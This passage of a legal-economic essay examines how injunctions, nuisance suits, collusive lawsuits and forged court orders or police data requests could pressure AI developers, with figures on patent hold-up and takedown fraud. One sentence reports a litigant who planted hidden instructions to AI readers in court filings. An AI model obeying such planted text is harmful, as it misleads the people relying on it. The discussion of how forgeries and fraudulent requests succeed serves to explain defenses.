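| V | Value the patented feature adds to each unit, compared with the next best alternative | $1 |
| M | The producer's margin on each unit, meaning its price minus the cost of making one more | $10 |
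| θ | Chance that a court finds the patent valid and infringed | 40% |
| C | Cost of redesigning the product to avoid the patent, as a fraction of the feature's total value | 20% |
| L | Fraction of the product's sales over the patent's life that an injunction would cost | 10% |
| B | Share of the gains from settling that the patent owner captures | 50% |

Without any hold-up, the royalty on each unit would be θ × B × V, which comes to 20 cents in the example. This is the model's benchmark. If the producer plans to fight in court and redesign the product only if it loses, the negotiated royalty exceeds the benchmark by the fraction

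C + ((M − V) / V) × L

In the example this is 0.2 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.1, or 110 percent, so the producer pays 42 cents instead of 20. The first term is the cost of redesigning. The second is the profit the producer would lose on the rest of the product while it was off the market, and it grows as the feature becomes a smaller part of the product. Patent strength is not in the formula because it affects the royalty and the benchmark equally.

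A more cautious producer might redesign the product while the case is pending. The overcharge is then C / θ, which is larger for weaker patents because the redesign is more likely to have been unnecessary. At a 50 percent chance of infringement, the same redesign cost produces an overcharge of 40 percent.

A patent owner can collect royalties even on a feature that adds no value. Suppose the producer could have used an equally good alternative but did not learn of the patent in time. The benchmark royalty is zero, but with a redesign cost of 20 cents a unit and the other numbers unchanged, the patent owner still collects 24 cents, all of it from hold-up.

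A producer that negotiates before the product exists can still be overcharged, because avoiding a doubtful patent means giving up the feature for certain, although a court might have declared the patent invalid. The overcharge is (1 − θ) / θ, or 100 percent for a patent with an even chance in court. Lemley and Shapiro find that courts can reduce hold-up by suspending an injunction long enough for the producer to redesign. If this prevents all lost sales in the first example, L falls to zero and the overcharge drops from 110 to 20 percent.

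Six technology companies that often defend patent suits, including Apple, Intel and Microsoft, funded the research, although Lemley and Shapiro say the conclusions are their own. Critics attacked the model's benchmark and assumptions. *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?* (Elhauge, 2008) argues that the model assumes constant demand, a single round of bargaining and equally informed parties, and that the royalties it predicts are often below the best rate for society. *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement* (Sidak, 2008) objects that the model ignores how weaker injunctions could discourage invention.

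These objections mainly concern whether patent owners receive too much, not whether the threat raises the price. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, accepted that it does, but considered the extra leverage a natural result of the right to exclude others. That defense is weaker for a temporary order, which a claimant can obtain before proving it has any such right.

### The eBay decision

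On May 15, 2006, ten weeks after RIM paid, the Supreme Court made such threats less credible. MercExchange owned a patent on a method for running an electronic marketplace and had not reached a license agreement with the auction site eBay. A jury found infringement, but the trial judge refused a permanent injunction. The Federal Circuit reversed that refusal under its general rule that a winning patent owner gets an injunction except in exceptional circumstances.

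In *eBay v. MercExchange*, the Supreme Court rejected that rule. To get an injunction, a patent owner must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, money would not be an adequate remedy, the balance of hardships favors an injunction, and the injunction would not harm the public interest. The Court also held that judges may not automatically deny injunctions to owners who do not use their patents. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, warned that when a patent covers only a small component of a product, the threat of an injunction may be used "simply for undue leverage in negotiations". Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices expected judges to keep granting injunctions in most patent cases.

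Seaman (2016), in *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay*, tested these expectations on 218 contested decisions by trial courts between May 2006 and December 2013. He separated patent assertion entities, firms that mainly make money by licensing patents and suing over them, from all other owners:

| Patent owner | Requests decided | Injunctions granted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent assertion entities | 25 | 4 | 16% |
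| All other owners | 193 | 154 | 80% |
| Total | 218 | 158 | 72.5% |

Before *eBay*, judges granted an injunction in about 95 percent of cases in which they found infringement. The second group in the table includes universities and individual inventors, some of whom make no products either. An earlier Federal Trade Commission report, which Seaman cites, found rates of 83 percent for owners who used their patents and 43 percent for those who did not. Competition between the parties mattered even more. Judges granted 87 percent of requests when the owner and the infringer competed and 25 percent when they did not.

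Seaman's sample contains only owners who won on infringement and then asked for an injunction, so it excludes anyone who settled or thought asking was pointless. Acri (2024), in *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases*, tried to capture the missing requests by studying lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2023. Compared with the years before *eBay*, requests for permanent injunctions fell by 87 percent among owners that do not manufacture and by 65 percent among operating companies, and grants fell by 91 and 67 percent, respectively. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, helped fund the study, and Acri favors stronger injunctions, but her figures support the other side's belief that *eBay* weakened the threat of an injunction.

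It may also have weakened owners who deserve protection. Acri points out that university laboratories, inventors and research companies are among the owners who do not manufacture. If a large company can use their inventions and pay only when a court orders it to, they have little power to negotiate a license. IPWatchdog's *By Codifying the eBay Factors, RESTORE Does Not Solve the Problem* (2024) adds that a large company can copy a startup's invention and drive the startup out of business, leaving it without a product to justify an injunction.

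This is a good argument against denying injunctions to every owner that doesn't manufacture anything, and the Supreme Court has refused to do so. A court can instead require the infringer to pay a continuing royalty, but it may set the royalty too low, and the owner has to fund a lawsuit to get it. Hold-up and refusal to pay for a license are both real problems. A judge can tell them apart only by examining the case, which takes more time than an emergency order allows.

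### East Texas, Waco and the choice of patent court

Patent owners could also strengthen their position by choosing where to sue. Until 2017, they could sue a company in almost any district where it sold its products. Many chose the Eastern District of Texas, especially its court in Marshall, and in 2015 the district received more than 40 percent of the country's patent cases.

Patent assertion firms chose the district mainly for procedures that helped patent owners, such as setting quick trial dates and seldom ending cases early. A defendant who cannot get a weak case dismissed has more reason to settle it. The firms did not go there for easy injunctions. In Seaman's data, judges in the district granted 61 percent of contested requests, and judges in Delaware, the firms' other favorite, granted 50 percent. Both rates were below the national average, although this may partly reflect the kinds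 of patent owner that sued in those districts.

In *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017), the Supreme Court held that, for patent venue, an American corporation "resides" only in its state of incorporation. A patent owner can otherwise sue it only where it has infringed and has a regular and established place of business. The Federal Circuit later held that Google's servers in a local internet provider's building did not count as such a place without an employee or agent working there. This protects an AI developer that only rents server space in East Texas, but only in patent cases. The competitor with a trade secret claim could still use the broader venue rules for ordinary lawsuits.

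Many patent owners moved to Waco, where Alan Albright became the only district judge in 2018 and publicly encouraged them to file. Many technology companies have offices in Austin, in the same district, which satisfied the new rule. By 2021, Albright was receiving nearly a quarter of the country's new patent cases. In July 2022, the district's chief judge ordered the clerk to distribute new Waco patent cases at random among twelve judges. In principle, a claimant's chance of drawing Albright fell from near certainty to about 8 percent, and filings in Waco dropped.

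The reassignment order worked much faster than the debate about Amarillo, because the chief judge wanted the change and needed nobody else's approval. But it covered only one courthouse and one kind of case, and patent owners returned to East Texas. In March 2026, BakerHostetler's *Second Time's The Charm?* called Marshall "the epicenter of U.S. patent litigation".

### Efforts to make injunctions easier again

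In February 2025, senators from both parties reintroduced the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, a one-sentence bill that would partly reverse *eBay*. IPWatchdog's *Coons, Cotton Reintroduce RESTORE Act on Injunctive Relief* (2025) explains that patent owners who proved infringement would again have a rebuttable presumption in favor of an injunction. The Office of Senator Coons (2025) argues that startups need reliable patents to raise money and negotiate deals. The House version went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US SB708* (2025) still listed that referral as its last action in June 2026.

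The Trump administration has pursued the same aim in court. Alston & Bird's *Renewed U.S. Interest in Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement* (2026) describes two statements that the Justice Department and the Patent Office filed in East Texas cases against Samsung. The agencies argued that a patent is a unique asset whose value is hard to calculate, so money may not compensate its owner, even one that makes no products. In the first case, the patent owner withdrew its request for a preliminary injunction before the judge ruled. The administration also urged the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods, to do so except in truly extraordinary circumstances. Alston & Bird expects American courts to attract more worldwide patent disputes, along with fights over anti-suit injunctions, if they grant more injunctions.

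The court did issue a ruling in the second case, *Collision Communications v. Samsung*. In October 2025 a jury in Marshall awarded Collision about $445 million for infringement of four wireless patents. Collision then asked the court to ban the infringing phones and tablets, relying partly on *Trump v. CASA*. Collision argued that federal judges must follow the practice of English equity courts in 1789, and that those courts treated continuing infringement as irreparable harm.

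On May 18, 2026, Judge Rodney Gilstrap denied the injunction. *Categorical Rules Cut Both Ways* (Crouch, 2026) reports that he rejected both the historical argument and Samsung's position that an owner without products can never show irreparable harm. He found that Collision had shown irreparable harm and that money was inadequate, but not that the balance of hardships or the public interest supported an injunction.

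Collision proposed giving Samsung one month to stop infringing its patent. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Judge Gilstrap's Opinion in Collision v. Samsung* (2026) reports that the judge found this hard to reconcile with Collision's argument at trial that Samsung had no non-infringing alternative. If Samsung could not design around the patent in a month, it would have had to stop selling or pay. The post suggests that Collision wanted leverage over the royalty and probably did not want Samsung out of the market. A judge should then ask whether that leverage would bring the royalty closer to the value of the invention or add a premium for Samsung's switching costs.

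Some patent lawyers regard the decision as a partial victory for patent owners. *Why Collision v. Samsung Is Actually A Win For Patent Owners* (Akhlaghi, 2026) argues that a 10 percent chance of a sales ban is worth far more than certain damages three years later. Leaving aside the delay, the ban would have to cost the infringer more than ten times the damages for this to be true. That is plausible for a phone, and for an AI model with thousands of patented or disputed parts.

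Collision has asked the Federal Circuit to reverse the decision. A former chief judge of that court and a group of startups support Collision (Davis, 2026, *Michel, Startups Back Injunction Bid In Samsung Patent Case*), while large technology companies filed briefs for Samsung in September (Kass, 2026, *Big Tech Backs Samsung At Fed. Circ. Over Patent Injunctions*). In August, the same court made preliminary injunctions harder to get when it held, in a dispute over electrical outlet covers, that a judge may not presume irreparable harm when deciding on one in a patent case (A&O Shearman, 2026, *Federal Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Over Claim Construction Errors*). The courts have therefore largely kept the *eBay* safeguards so far, despite the administration's efforts.

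### Suits filed for their cost

A claimant with no real chance of winning can still profit from a lawsuit if defending it is expensive. David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell showed how in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (1985). The claimant pays a small amount to file. The defendant must then settle, pay to defend itself, or lose by default. The claimant doesn't have to decide whether to spend more or withdraw until the defendant has spent money on its defense.

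Suppose filing costs $20,000 and the first round of defense costs $500,000. A claimant that knows its case is worthless can demand $400,000. Paying saves the defendant $100,000 compared with defending the suit, even if it is certain to win. If the defendant refuses, the claimant drops the suit and loses only $20,000. The suit is profitable whenever the expected settlement exceeds the cost of filing.

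Defense costs in patent litigation can be much higher. A 2015 survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association, which Seaman cites, put the median cost of a patent suit with more than $25 million at stake above $5 million. A frozen account or service adds to the pressure, as it did for the online sellers in the Schedule A suits.

A defendant that expects many such suits may refuse to settle any of them, to deter future claimants. Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed making that refusal believable by letting a defendant ask the court in advance to bar any settlement. A claimant with a worthless case would then have nothing to gain from filing. An honest claimant could still go to trial but would lose the chance of a quick and cheap settlement.

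### Why penalties for abusive suits seldom apply

Antitrust law can punish a company for using lawsuits to harm a competitor, but only within narrow limits, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government, which includes going to court. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), film studios had sued hotel operators who rented videodiscs to guests, and lost. The operators had responded to the suit by claiming it was a sham meant to suppress competition.

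The Supreme Court set a two-part test. The suit must first be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. Only then may a judge ask whether the claimant was trying to hurt a competitor through the litigation process rather than its result. The studios had an arguable copyright claim, so their motive did not matter. For the same reason, the claimant with a 30 percent chance in the invented example would be safe even if its emails showed that it cared only about the shutdown.

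Even proving that a lawsuit was a sham may not make the party that filed it pay. In 2011 the drug company AbbVie and a partner sued two makers of rival testosterone gels. Under federal drug law, such a suit can automatically delay approval of the rival product for up to 30 months. A federal appeals court agreed in 2020 that one of the suits was a sham, but threw out a $448 million award because the law the Federal Trade Commission sued under did not authorize it.

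Rule 11, which forbids baseless claims and improper purposes, applies to more kinds of lawsuit than antitrust law does. But a party seeking sanctions must first give its opponent 21 days to withdraw the challenged filing, and withdrawing it avoids the motion. A temporary restraining order normally lasts 14 days, so a claimant could obtain one, keep it for the full 14 days and withdraw the complaint a week later without facing a Rule 11 motion. The judge can use other powers to punish bad faith, but must first find that it occurred. Sanctions are also discretionary and limited to what deterrence requires, and the money often goes to the court.

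Patent law allows larger penalties, because a judge can make the loser pay the winner's legal fees in an exceptional case. In one such case, a court ordered Dartmouth College and a supplement maker to pay $9 million over an "unreasonable" vitamin patent suit. Law360's *3 Federal Circuit Clashes To Watch In July* lists their appeal. A penalty of that size would deter most nuisance suits, but not one from a competitor that expected a shutdown to bring it $15 million in new customers.

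Courts can also require people who repeatedly file meritless suits to get permission before filing another. California's vexatious litigant law mainly covers people who represent themselves, such as those who have lost at least five cases in seven years. A company with lawyers does not fit this description. A federal judge can restrict such a company under the court's general powers, but the company may be able to file through a new subsidiary until a judge notices the connection. The restriction also comes too late to prevent the first few suits, and one successful request is enough to freeze a service.

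Most states have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which people file to silence critics. California's law lets a defendant ask for early dismissal of a suit that arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The claimant must then show a probability of winning, and usually pays the defendant's legal fees if it cannot. This could help an AI developer sued over a chatbot's answers about a politician, although courts have not settled how far such answers count as the developer's speech. It would not help much against a patent or trade secret claim. California also exempts enforcement suits by public prosecutors and some suits brought purely in the public interest. Federal courts disagree about whether to apply state anti-SLAPP laws.

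There are good reasons to keep the penalties mild. People with new legal theories often look likely to lose at first, and a small nonprofit suing an AI developer might not survive a multimillion-dollar fee award. But when penalties are mild and come only later, a defendant still has to decide on its own, at the start of the case, how much it would pay to avoid an order.

### What an AI developer would pay to avoid a halt

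An AI developer should rationally pay no more to settle than the sum of its expected damages, its defense costs and the expected cost of a halt. Suppose again that the claim is worth $2 million and has a 30 percent chance of success. Defending against it would cost $3 million, and an order would stop the service for ten days, costing the developer $20 million a day.

| Chance of a ten-day halt | Expected cost of the halt | Most the developer would pay |
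|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $3.6m |
| 1% | $2m | $5.6m |
| 5% | $10m | $13.6m |
| 20% | $40m | $43.6m |

At a 5 percent chance of a halt, the possible settlement is almost seven times the value of the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the halt and the legal fees. A loss of $20 million a day is plausible for a leading developer, since Anthropic's annualized revenue of nearly $20 billion is about $55 million a day. However, subscribers may keep paying through a short outage, so the cost depends mostly on how many of them leave.

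The settlement price also depends on how quickly the developer can work around an order. If a filter on the model's answers would satisfy the claimant, the threat is worth little more than the cost of the filter. If the developer has to retrain the model, the service may lose months of sales, and the formula from Lemley and Shapiro gives a large overcharge. Suppose the disputed data accounts for 20 cents of a $10 monthly margin, retraining costs half of the data's total value, and the injunction would cost the developer a twelfth of its sales. The other $9.80 of margin is 49 times the data's 20 cents, so the overcharge is 0.5 + 49 × 1/12, or about 460 percent.

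The developer has some protection in court because judges weigh the hardship to each side, which counts against an order that would do great damage. Collision lost partly for this reason. In a patent case, the developer could also request a large injunction bond, as Samsung did when it asked for $1 billion in a dispute over televisions (Law360's *Samsung Seeks $1B Bond If Pictiva's Injunction Bid Granted*). Both defenses require the judge to hear from the developer before ruling.

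So far, there is little evidence that plaintiffs in AI cases have successfully used the threat of a court order to force a payment. Perplexity successfully appealed Amazon's injunction. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors followed a ruling that exposed it to heavy damages for pirated books, not a threat to shut down its models. But successful cases may be hard to find, because companies often keep settlements confidential and a developer that pays to avoid an order may do so before a court rules.

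A quick stay reduces the threat's settlement value. If the developer in the table could get a higher court to suspend the order after one day, the halt would cost $20 million instead of $200 million. With a 5 percent chance of an order, the most the developer would pay to settle would fall from $13.6 million to $4.6 million. A start-up that would lose its only large customer on the first day would gain much less from a stay.

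## Collusive suits, invented defendants and forged orders

A developer that can afford lawyers will usually contest an order that threatens its service. But some orders go unopposed because both sides want the same result or the supposed opponent does not exist, and a forger can produce an order without going to court.

### Friendly suits

In a collusive suit, both sides want the same order and only pretend to disagree. American courts have long refused to decide such cases. A leading authority is *Lord v. Veazie* (1850), a U.S. Supreme Court case that arose from a dispute over the Penobscot River in Maine. In 1846 the state legislature gave William and Daniel Moor the sole right to navigate the river. John Veazie held many shares in a canal and railroad company that also claimed a right to use the river, and he was fighting a Boston bank for control of the company.

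In August 1848 Veazie signed a paper selling 250 of his shares to Nathaniel Lord for $6,000 and promising that the company's stockholders had the right to use the river. A month later Lord sued him over that promise. The two men agreed on the facts and asked the trial judge to enter judgment for Veazie as a formality, so they could take the legal question to the Supreme Court. A favorable ruling there would have given them a precedent against the Moors and the bank, who knew nothing about the case.

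Wyman Moor, who was suing Veazie in Maine over the same river rights, found out and asked the Supreme Court to dismiss the case. He pointed out that Veazie was the son and Lord the son-in-law of the same man. Chief Justice Roger Taney concluded that the two men had made their contract to sue over it. He called the judgment a nullity and the proceeding a contempt of court. By the time Moor objected, the case had been ready for decision for more than ten months, so a faster court might have ruled without hearing from him.

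Taney said that courts encourage people with a real dispute to agree on the facts and skip formalities to save money. A genuine settlement, such as the agreed order that banned facial recognition in Rite Aid's stores, is therefore not collusive merely because both sides accept it.

In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant using the name Roach sued his landlord in Indiana for charging more than the wartime rent controls allowed. The landlord argued that the statute was unconstitutional, and the district court agreed and dismissed the suit. The U.S. Supreme Court vacated that judgment because the landlord had arranged the case. The tenant stated in an affidavit that he had sued under a false name at the landlord's request, had never met or paid his own lawyer, and had learned from a local newspaper how much money he was demanding.

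The government did not claim that anyone had given the court false facts about the rent. The Supreme Court still held that a judge cannot safely decide a case without an "honest and actual antagonistic assertion of rights", especially when a statute's validity is at stake.

### Why judges seldom notice

American judges rely on the parties to supply the facts and raise objections. If both parties want the order, their filings make the case look easy, and a busy judge has good reason to sign. In both of these cases, the objector had a large interest in the outcome. Moor had his river rights, and the federal government had joined the rent case to defend its statute. Someone with less at stake might not have heard of the lawsuit or had the money to intervene.

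An AI developer could use a friendly suit to block a correction it does not want. Suppose a regulator is about to require the developer to retrain a model. A customer sues, claiming that its contract entitles it to the model unchanged, and the developer consents to an injunction against retraining. The developer then tells the regulator that a court has forbidden the retraining. The injunction would not bind the regulator, which was not a party, but it would give the developer an excuse for delay. A judge who learned of the arrangement could void the injunction, but someone would first have to prove that the dispute was a sham.

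### Search engines and other people's court orders

The closest precedent for an AI system that defers to courts is Google's treatment of libel judgments. If a judge finds that a blogger has defamed someone and orders the blogger to delete a post, the order does not bind Google. But the winner can send Google a copy and ask it to "deindex" the page, which removes it from search results. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.H. Prosecution for Forgery That Had Been Aimed at Getting Material Vanished* explains that Google often agrees, on the theory that a court has found the material false. The policy helps people who have been libeled and spares Google from investigating whether each post is true.

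The law professor Eugene Volokh (2021), in *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, studied how people exploited this policy. He searched the Lumen Database, a public archive to which Google forwards removal requests, for American libel orders submitted between 2012 and mid-October 2016. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles* reprints his introduction, which gives these counts:

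| Kind of order | Number |
|---|---|
| Seemingly legitimate | About 700 |
| Apparently forged | Over 90 |
| Defendant possibly invented | Over 30 |
| Real defendant who apparently falsely claimed to have written the post | Likely over 30 |
| Aimed at government documents or news articles the defendant had not written | About 10 |
| No apparent real attempt to find and notify the defendant | About 60 |

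More than 200 of the orders are suspicious, or between a fifth and a quarter of the total. Harvard Law School's *shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* gives an earlier count of close to 200 suspicious orders among 700. Either way, the proportion is approximate. Volokh included some forgeries from after October 2016, and he considers the evidence less clear for the false claims of authorship and the cases with poor notice. He also warns that some orders that looked legitimate may involve frauds too subtle for him to catch.

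Some of the forgeries were crude. In 2016 Google deindexed a business newspaper's article about the company MergeworthRX after receiving a forged Florida judgment that declared the article libelous. The case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit, and the company had never sued the reporter. Volokh believes Google identifies most forgeries, because it appears to check most submissions against court records.

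That check does not expose a fraud inside a real lawsuit. An organizer who invents a defendant sends the court both a complaint and an answer in which the supposed defendant admits everything and agrees to an injunction. In another version, a real person who had nothing to do with the post signs the confession, sometimes before a notary. In both versions, the judge sees what looks like a dispute the parties have already settled.

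Other claimants made little effort to find the author. They got permission to give notice by publication, which the author was almost certain to miss, and won by default. Such a judgment would be of little use in an ordinary lawsuit, because the defendant could later have it set aside, but these claimants only needed to show it to Google.

### How the frauds came to light

Volokh and Paul Alan Levy, a lawyer at Public Citizen, found about 25 similar lawsuits. Public Citizen's *Dozens of suspicious court cases, with missing defendants* reports that every defendant had supposedly agreed to an injunction, which some courts issued in less than a week. Fifteen of the cases gave an address for the defendant. A private investigator visited or traced those addresses and could not find any of the defendants there.

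Some authors learned of the court orders from the websites that hosted their posts. Matthew Chan of Georgia had written a negative Yelp review of a dentist. According to ABA Journal's *Are lawsuits using fake defendants to get material removed from websites?*, Yelp emailed him months later to say that it would remove the review because of a court order against him. Nobody had sued him, and the order spelled the defendant's first name "Mathew", with one t.

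These discoveries depended on Google sending its removal requests to a public archive, the courts letting outsiders read the case files, and Yelp telling the author why his review was coming down. An AI developer that received such an order might comply by adding a filter that stops its chatbot from repeating an allegation. Unless the developer published the order or told the person who made the allegation, nobody outside the company would have much reason to look for a fraud.

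A few of the people responsible faced punishment. Don Lichterman, who ran several small music labels, pleaded guilty after forging an order to send to the blog host WordPress, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two past prosecutions for forged court orders in libel takedown cases*. A judge convicted Garner Ted Aukerman of contempt over a fraudulent order. Michael Arnstein, a New York gem dealer who forged orders to remove criticism of his business, received nine months in prison. Lumen reports that the Texas attorney general sued Solvera Group, a reputation management company, accusing it of filing lawsuits with fictitious plaintiffs and defendants.

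The attempts continued even after people were punished. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What seems like a court's 'judgement entry'* describes an apparent court order that demanded the removal of Volokh's post about Aukerman's forgery. Someone later claimed to own Volokh's article on fraudulent takedowns in a copyright notice to Google, but Google left the article in its search results.

### A market in orders

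Google's policy made a judgment against an obscure blogger useful to anyone with embarrassing search results, and some reputation management companies were willing to supply one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *CBS News Story on Forged Court Orders Aimed at Vanishing Posts* quotes a reporter asking how links from a $7,500 removal contract had ended up in a forged order with the client's name on it.

Forging court orders to remove web pages may remain profitable even with good screening. Suppose a company charges $7,500 only if the page disappears, and each forgery costs it $100. If Google catches nine out of ten, the company still earns an average of $750 per attempt, or $650 after the cost of the forgery. A 1 percent chance of a $65,000 penalty on each attempt would cancel that profit. Screening therefore works much better if a failed attempt also carries a serious risk of punishment.

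Techdirt's *More Shady Libel Lawsuits Resulting In Dubious Delisting Court Orders Uncovered* (2017) reported that Google had begun refusing some orders obtained in dubious lawsuits. But Techdirt worried that a case then before the California Supreme Court would take away that choice. In that case, a lower court had ordered Yelp to remove reviews after a lawyer won a default judgment against the reviewer, although the lawyer had not sued Yelp.

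In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a divided California Supreme Court ruled for Yelp. Volokh argues that his findings support the result, because websites with no legal duty to obey orders against other people can ask for more documents and refuse if they remain suspicious. He objected on the same grounds to a proposal in Congress to remove platforms' protection from libel suits if they leave material up after receiving a court order.

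The drawback is that someone with a genuine judgment depends on Google's goodwill. A company that is free to ignore suspicious orders could also ignore inconvenient ones, and outsiders can't always tell why it ignored an order.

An AI developer is more exposed to these frauds when it voluntarily acts on an order against someone else, such as a judgment that a blogger's allegation is false, than when it is the defendant. As the defendant, it receives the court papers and can contest the claim itself, so nobody can invent a defendant in its place. Blocking one allegation is also far less disruptive than shutting down its service, so the developer has less reason to investigate the order. The search engine precedent is therefore a better guide to orders that steer a model than to orders that freeze it.

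### Forged requests from police accounts

Technology companies also defer to the police. Police in the United States normally need a subpoena or warrant to get a customer's data. If someone is in imminent danger, police can send an emergency data request instead. No judge reviews these requests, and the company may choose whether to answer.

In 2021 hackers sent forged requests for user data to many companies, apparently from hacked police email accounts. Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers Who Used Forged Legal Requests* (2022) reports that Apple and Meta gave the hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. People familiar with the investigation said the hackers used the information for harassment and probably for financial fraud. The chat service Discord confirmed that a request came from a real police account before handing over data, and learned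 only later that an intruder controlled the account.

Companies granted most emergency requests. Apple provided data in response to 93 percent of the 1,162 it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta provided some data for 77 percent of the 21,700 it received in the first half of 2021. Many requests were presumably genuine, and refusing a genuine one could lead to a death, so these rates do not prove carelessness. Allison Nixon of the security company Unit 221B said that employees free to respond quickly had often saved people.

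Criminals made a business of exploiting this willingness to help. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) found a seller who charged between $1,000 and $3,000 for each successful request and offered refunds for failures. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes another who sold stolen subpoenas to help buyers pose as police. The FBI advises companies to look for altered signatures and for legal references that do not match the sender's country, and to contact the issuing authority if in doubt. PayPal rejected one forged request about child trafficking even though it included a case number and a legal code.

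By late 2024, 60 companies were sending all their police requests through Kodex, a startup that pools information about the officials who make them and gives higher ratings to those with a long record of valid requests. Over a year it processed 1,597 emergency requests, of which 485, or about 30 percent, failed a second round of verification. It also suspended nearly 4,000 police users. A failed check does not prove that a request was fake, but a company can apparently reject many requests if it looks more closely.

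Hackers then targeted the systems that verify police data requests. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* reports that they had begun targeting Kodex accounts. Paganini (2025), in *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*, describes a fraudulent account in Google's portal for police requests. Google disabled the account before anyone used it to request data.

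Impersonating police by email also continued to work. In *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, Jacobs recounts how the internet provider Charter gave a New York gamer's name and home address to a member of a hacking group. The group had registered a web domain resembling that of the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida. It also faked the office's phone number and used real officers' names, so the details in the request would have matched if a company had checked them. Amazon caught a similar impersonator after noticing irregularities and has since added safeguards that it will not describe. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies with no common email format, which makes a false address hard to recognize.

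In September 2026 the British financial company Revolut admitted that it had given customer data to fraudsters who wrote from a genuine government email account. The fraudsters appear to have targeted wealthy people, many of them in the cryptocurrency business. Revolut blocked the address and alerted its regulators and the government agency (Martin, 2026, *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*). The same kind of deception had worked on Discord five years earlier.

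Fraudsters can request account freezes as well as data. Kodex's founder, Matt Donahue, told KrebsOnSecurity that prospective customers were worried about fake requests to freeze accounts and seize the money in them. A freeze request can build trust because it seems like a small favor that reveals nothing, and the impostor can return weeks later to ask the company to transfer the funds. An AI developer might also see little harm in suspending one customer's account, even if the customer depends on it to run a business.

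### Checking that an order is genuine

Volokh advises anyone who receives a court order to look it up in the court's records and, if possible, to contact the person whose material it would remove. Most American courts keep their files open to the public, and many put them online. But if a judge has sealed the file, the clerk can say only that it is sealed. Volokh encountered this problem with orders that erase criminal records, and he suggests that courts create a way to confirm that a copy matches the sealed original.

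A genuine emergency order can also be hard to verify if it is sealed, like the one Microsoft obtained against the Rustock botnet. A hosting company that received such an order at night might find nothing on the public docket and nobody at the clerk's office to ask.

A digital signature would let recipients check immediately whether a court order is genuine. The court keeps a secret code, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the text of the order to produce a signature, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature belongs to that text. Changing one word makes the check fail, and a forger cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. A picture of a judge's handwritten signature gives no such protection. Forgers usually copy and paste the judge's signature from another document, according to Senator Ron Wyden's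 office in *Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Combat Counterfeit Court Orders* (2021).

The U.S. Senate's *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* would have required federal, state and tribal courts to sign certain orders digitally. A federal agency would have offered courts a free signing service. Recipients could have checked signatures at no cost on a public website or through a programming interface, which would have let a developer's software check an order automatically. Volokh and Yelp were among the bill's supporters.

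The bill would have given the government two years to set standards, and federal courts another six before covered orders needed a valid signature, with some exceptions. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the courts' deadline would have fallen in 2029.

The bill also covered only orders "directed to a person other than a party", such as an order for an internet company to carry out a wiretap or hand over a domain name. An injunction against an AI developer that was a party to the case would not have qualified. On a literal reading, an order telling a blogger to delete a post would not have qualified either, and that is the kind of order people most often showed to Google. The judiciary's policymaking body could add other types of order, but apparently only if they were also directed to non-parties.

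ProPublica's entry for the *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (2021) lists no action after the Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on July 29, 2021. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. In 2026, someone who receives an order can still look up most federal cases in PACER, the courts' paid online records system, telephone the clerk or request a certified copy. State systems vary. Some courts may sign orders digitally by choice, but unless all courts do so, a missing digital signature does not show that an order is fake.

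These checks matter more if an AI system reads orders itself, because text made to look like legal authority can mislead language models. In August 2026 a Connecticut judge withdrew a litigant's electronic filing privileges because the litigant's filings contained hidden instructions to AI readers, according to the legal news site Above the Law.

### What a signature cannot prove

A signature shows that the holder of the court's key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the parties had a real dispute. The government's online copy of *Lord v. Veazie* is attested to be unaltered since its release. The trial court could have validly signed its judgment in that case in the same way, and the judgment would still have been void.

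The same is true of most of the suspicious orders in Volokh's count. About 130 of them came from real lawsuits, so universal digital signatures would have exposed only the 90 or so forgeries. The remaining frauds require different checks:

| Problem | Court records | Digital signature | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged order | Usually reveal it | Reveals it if the court signs all its orders | Asking the clerk |
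| Invented defendant | Seldom reveal it | Does not reveal it | Trying to find the defendant |
| False claim of authorship | Seldom reveal it | Does not reveal it | Contacting the real author |
| Collusive suit | May contain clues | Does not reveal it | Notifying outsiders whom the order would harm |
| Order no longer in force | Reveal it if up to date | Does not reveal it | Asking the court that issued it or a higher court |
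| Stolen court account or key | May reveal it | May wrongly confirm the order | Calling the court on an independently found number |

A genuine order can be out of date. A higher court suspended Amazon's injunction against Perplexity within weeks, but if the trial judge had signed the injunction digitally, a copy would still have passed a signature check after the suspension. A recipient would also need a current record of stays and reversals.

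Checks for collusion and invented defendants take the longest. Software can verify a signature in less than a second, but Volokh's investigator had to search for defendants who turned out not to exist, and Moor learned of the Penobscot case only after it had reached the Supreme Court.

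## Contradictory orders from different courts

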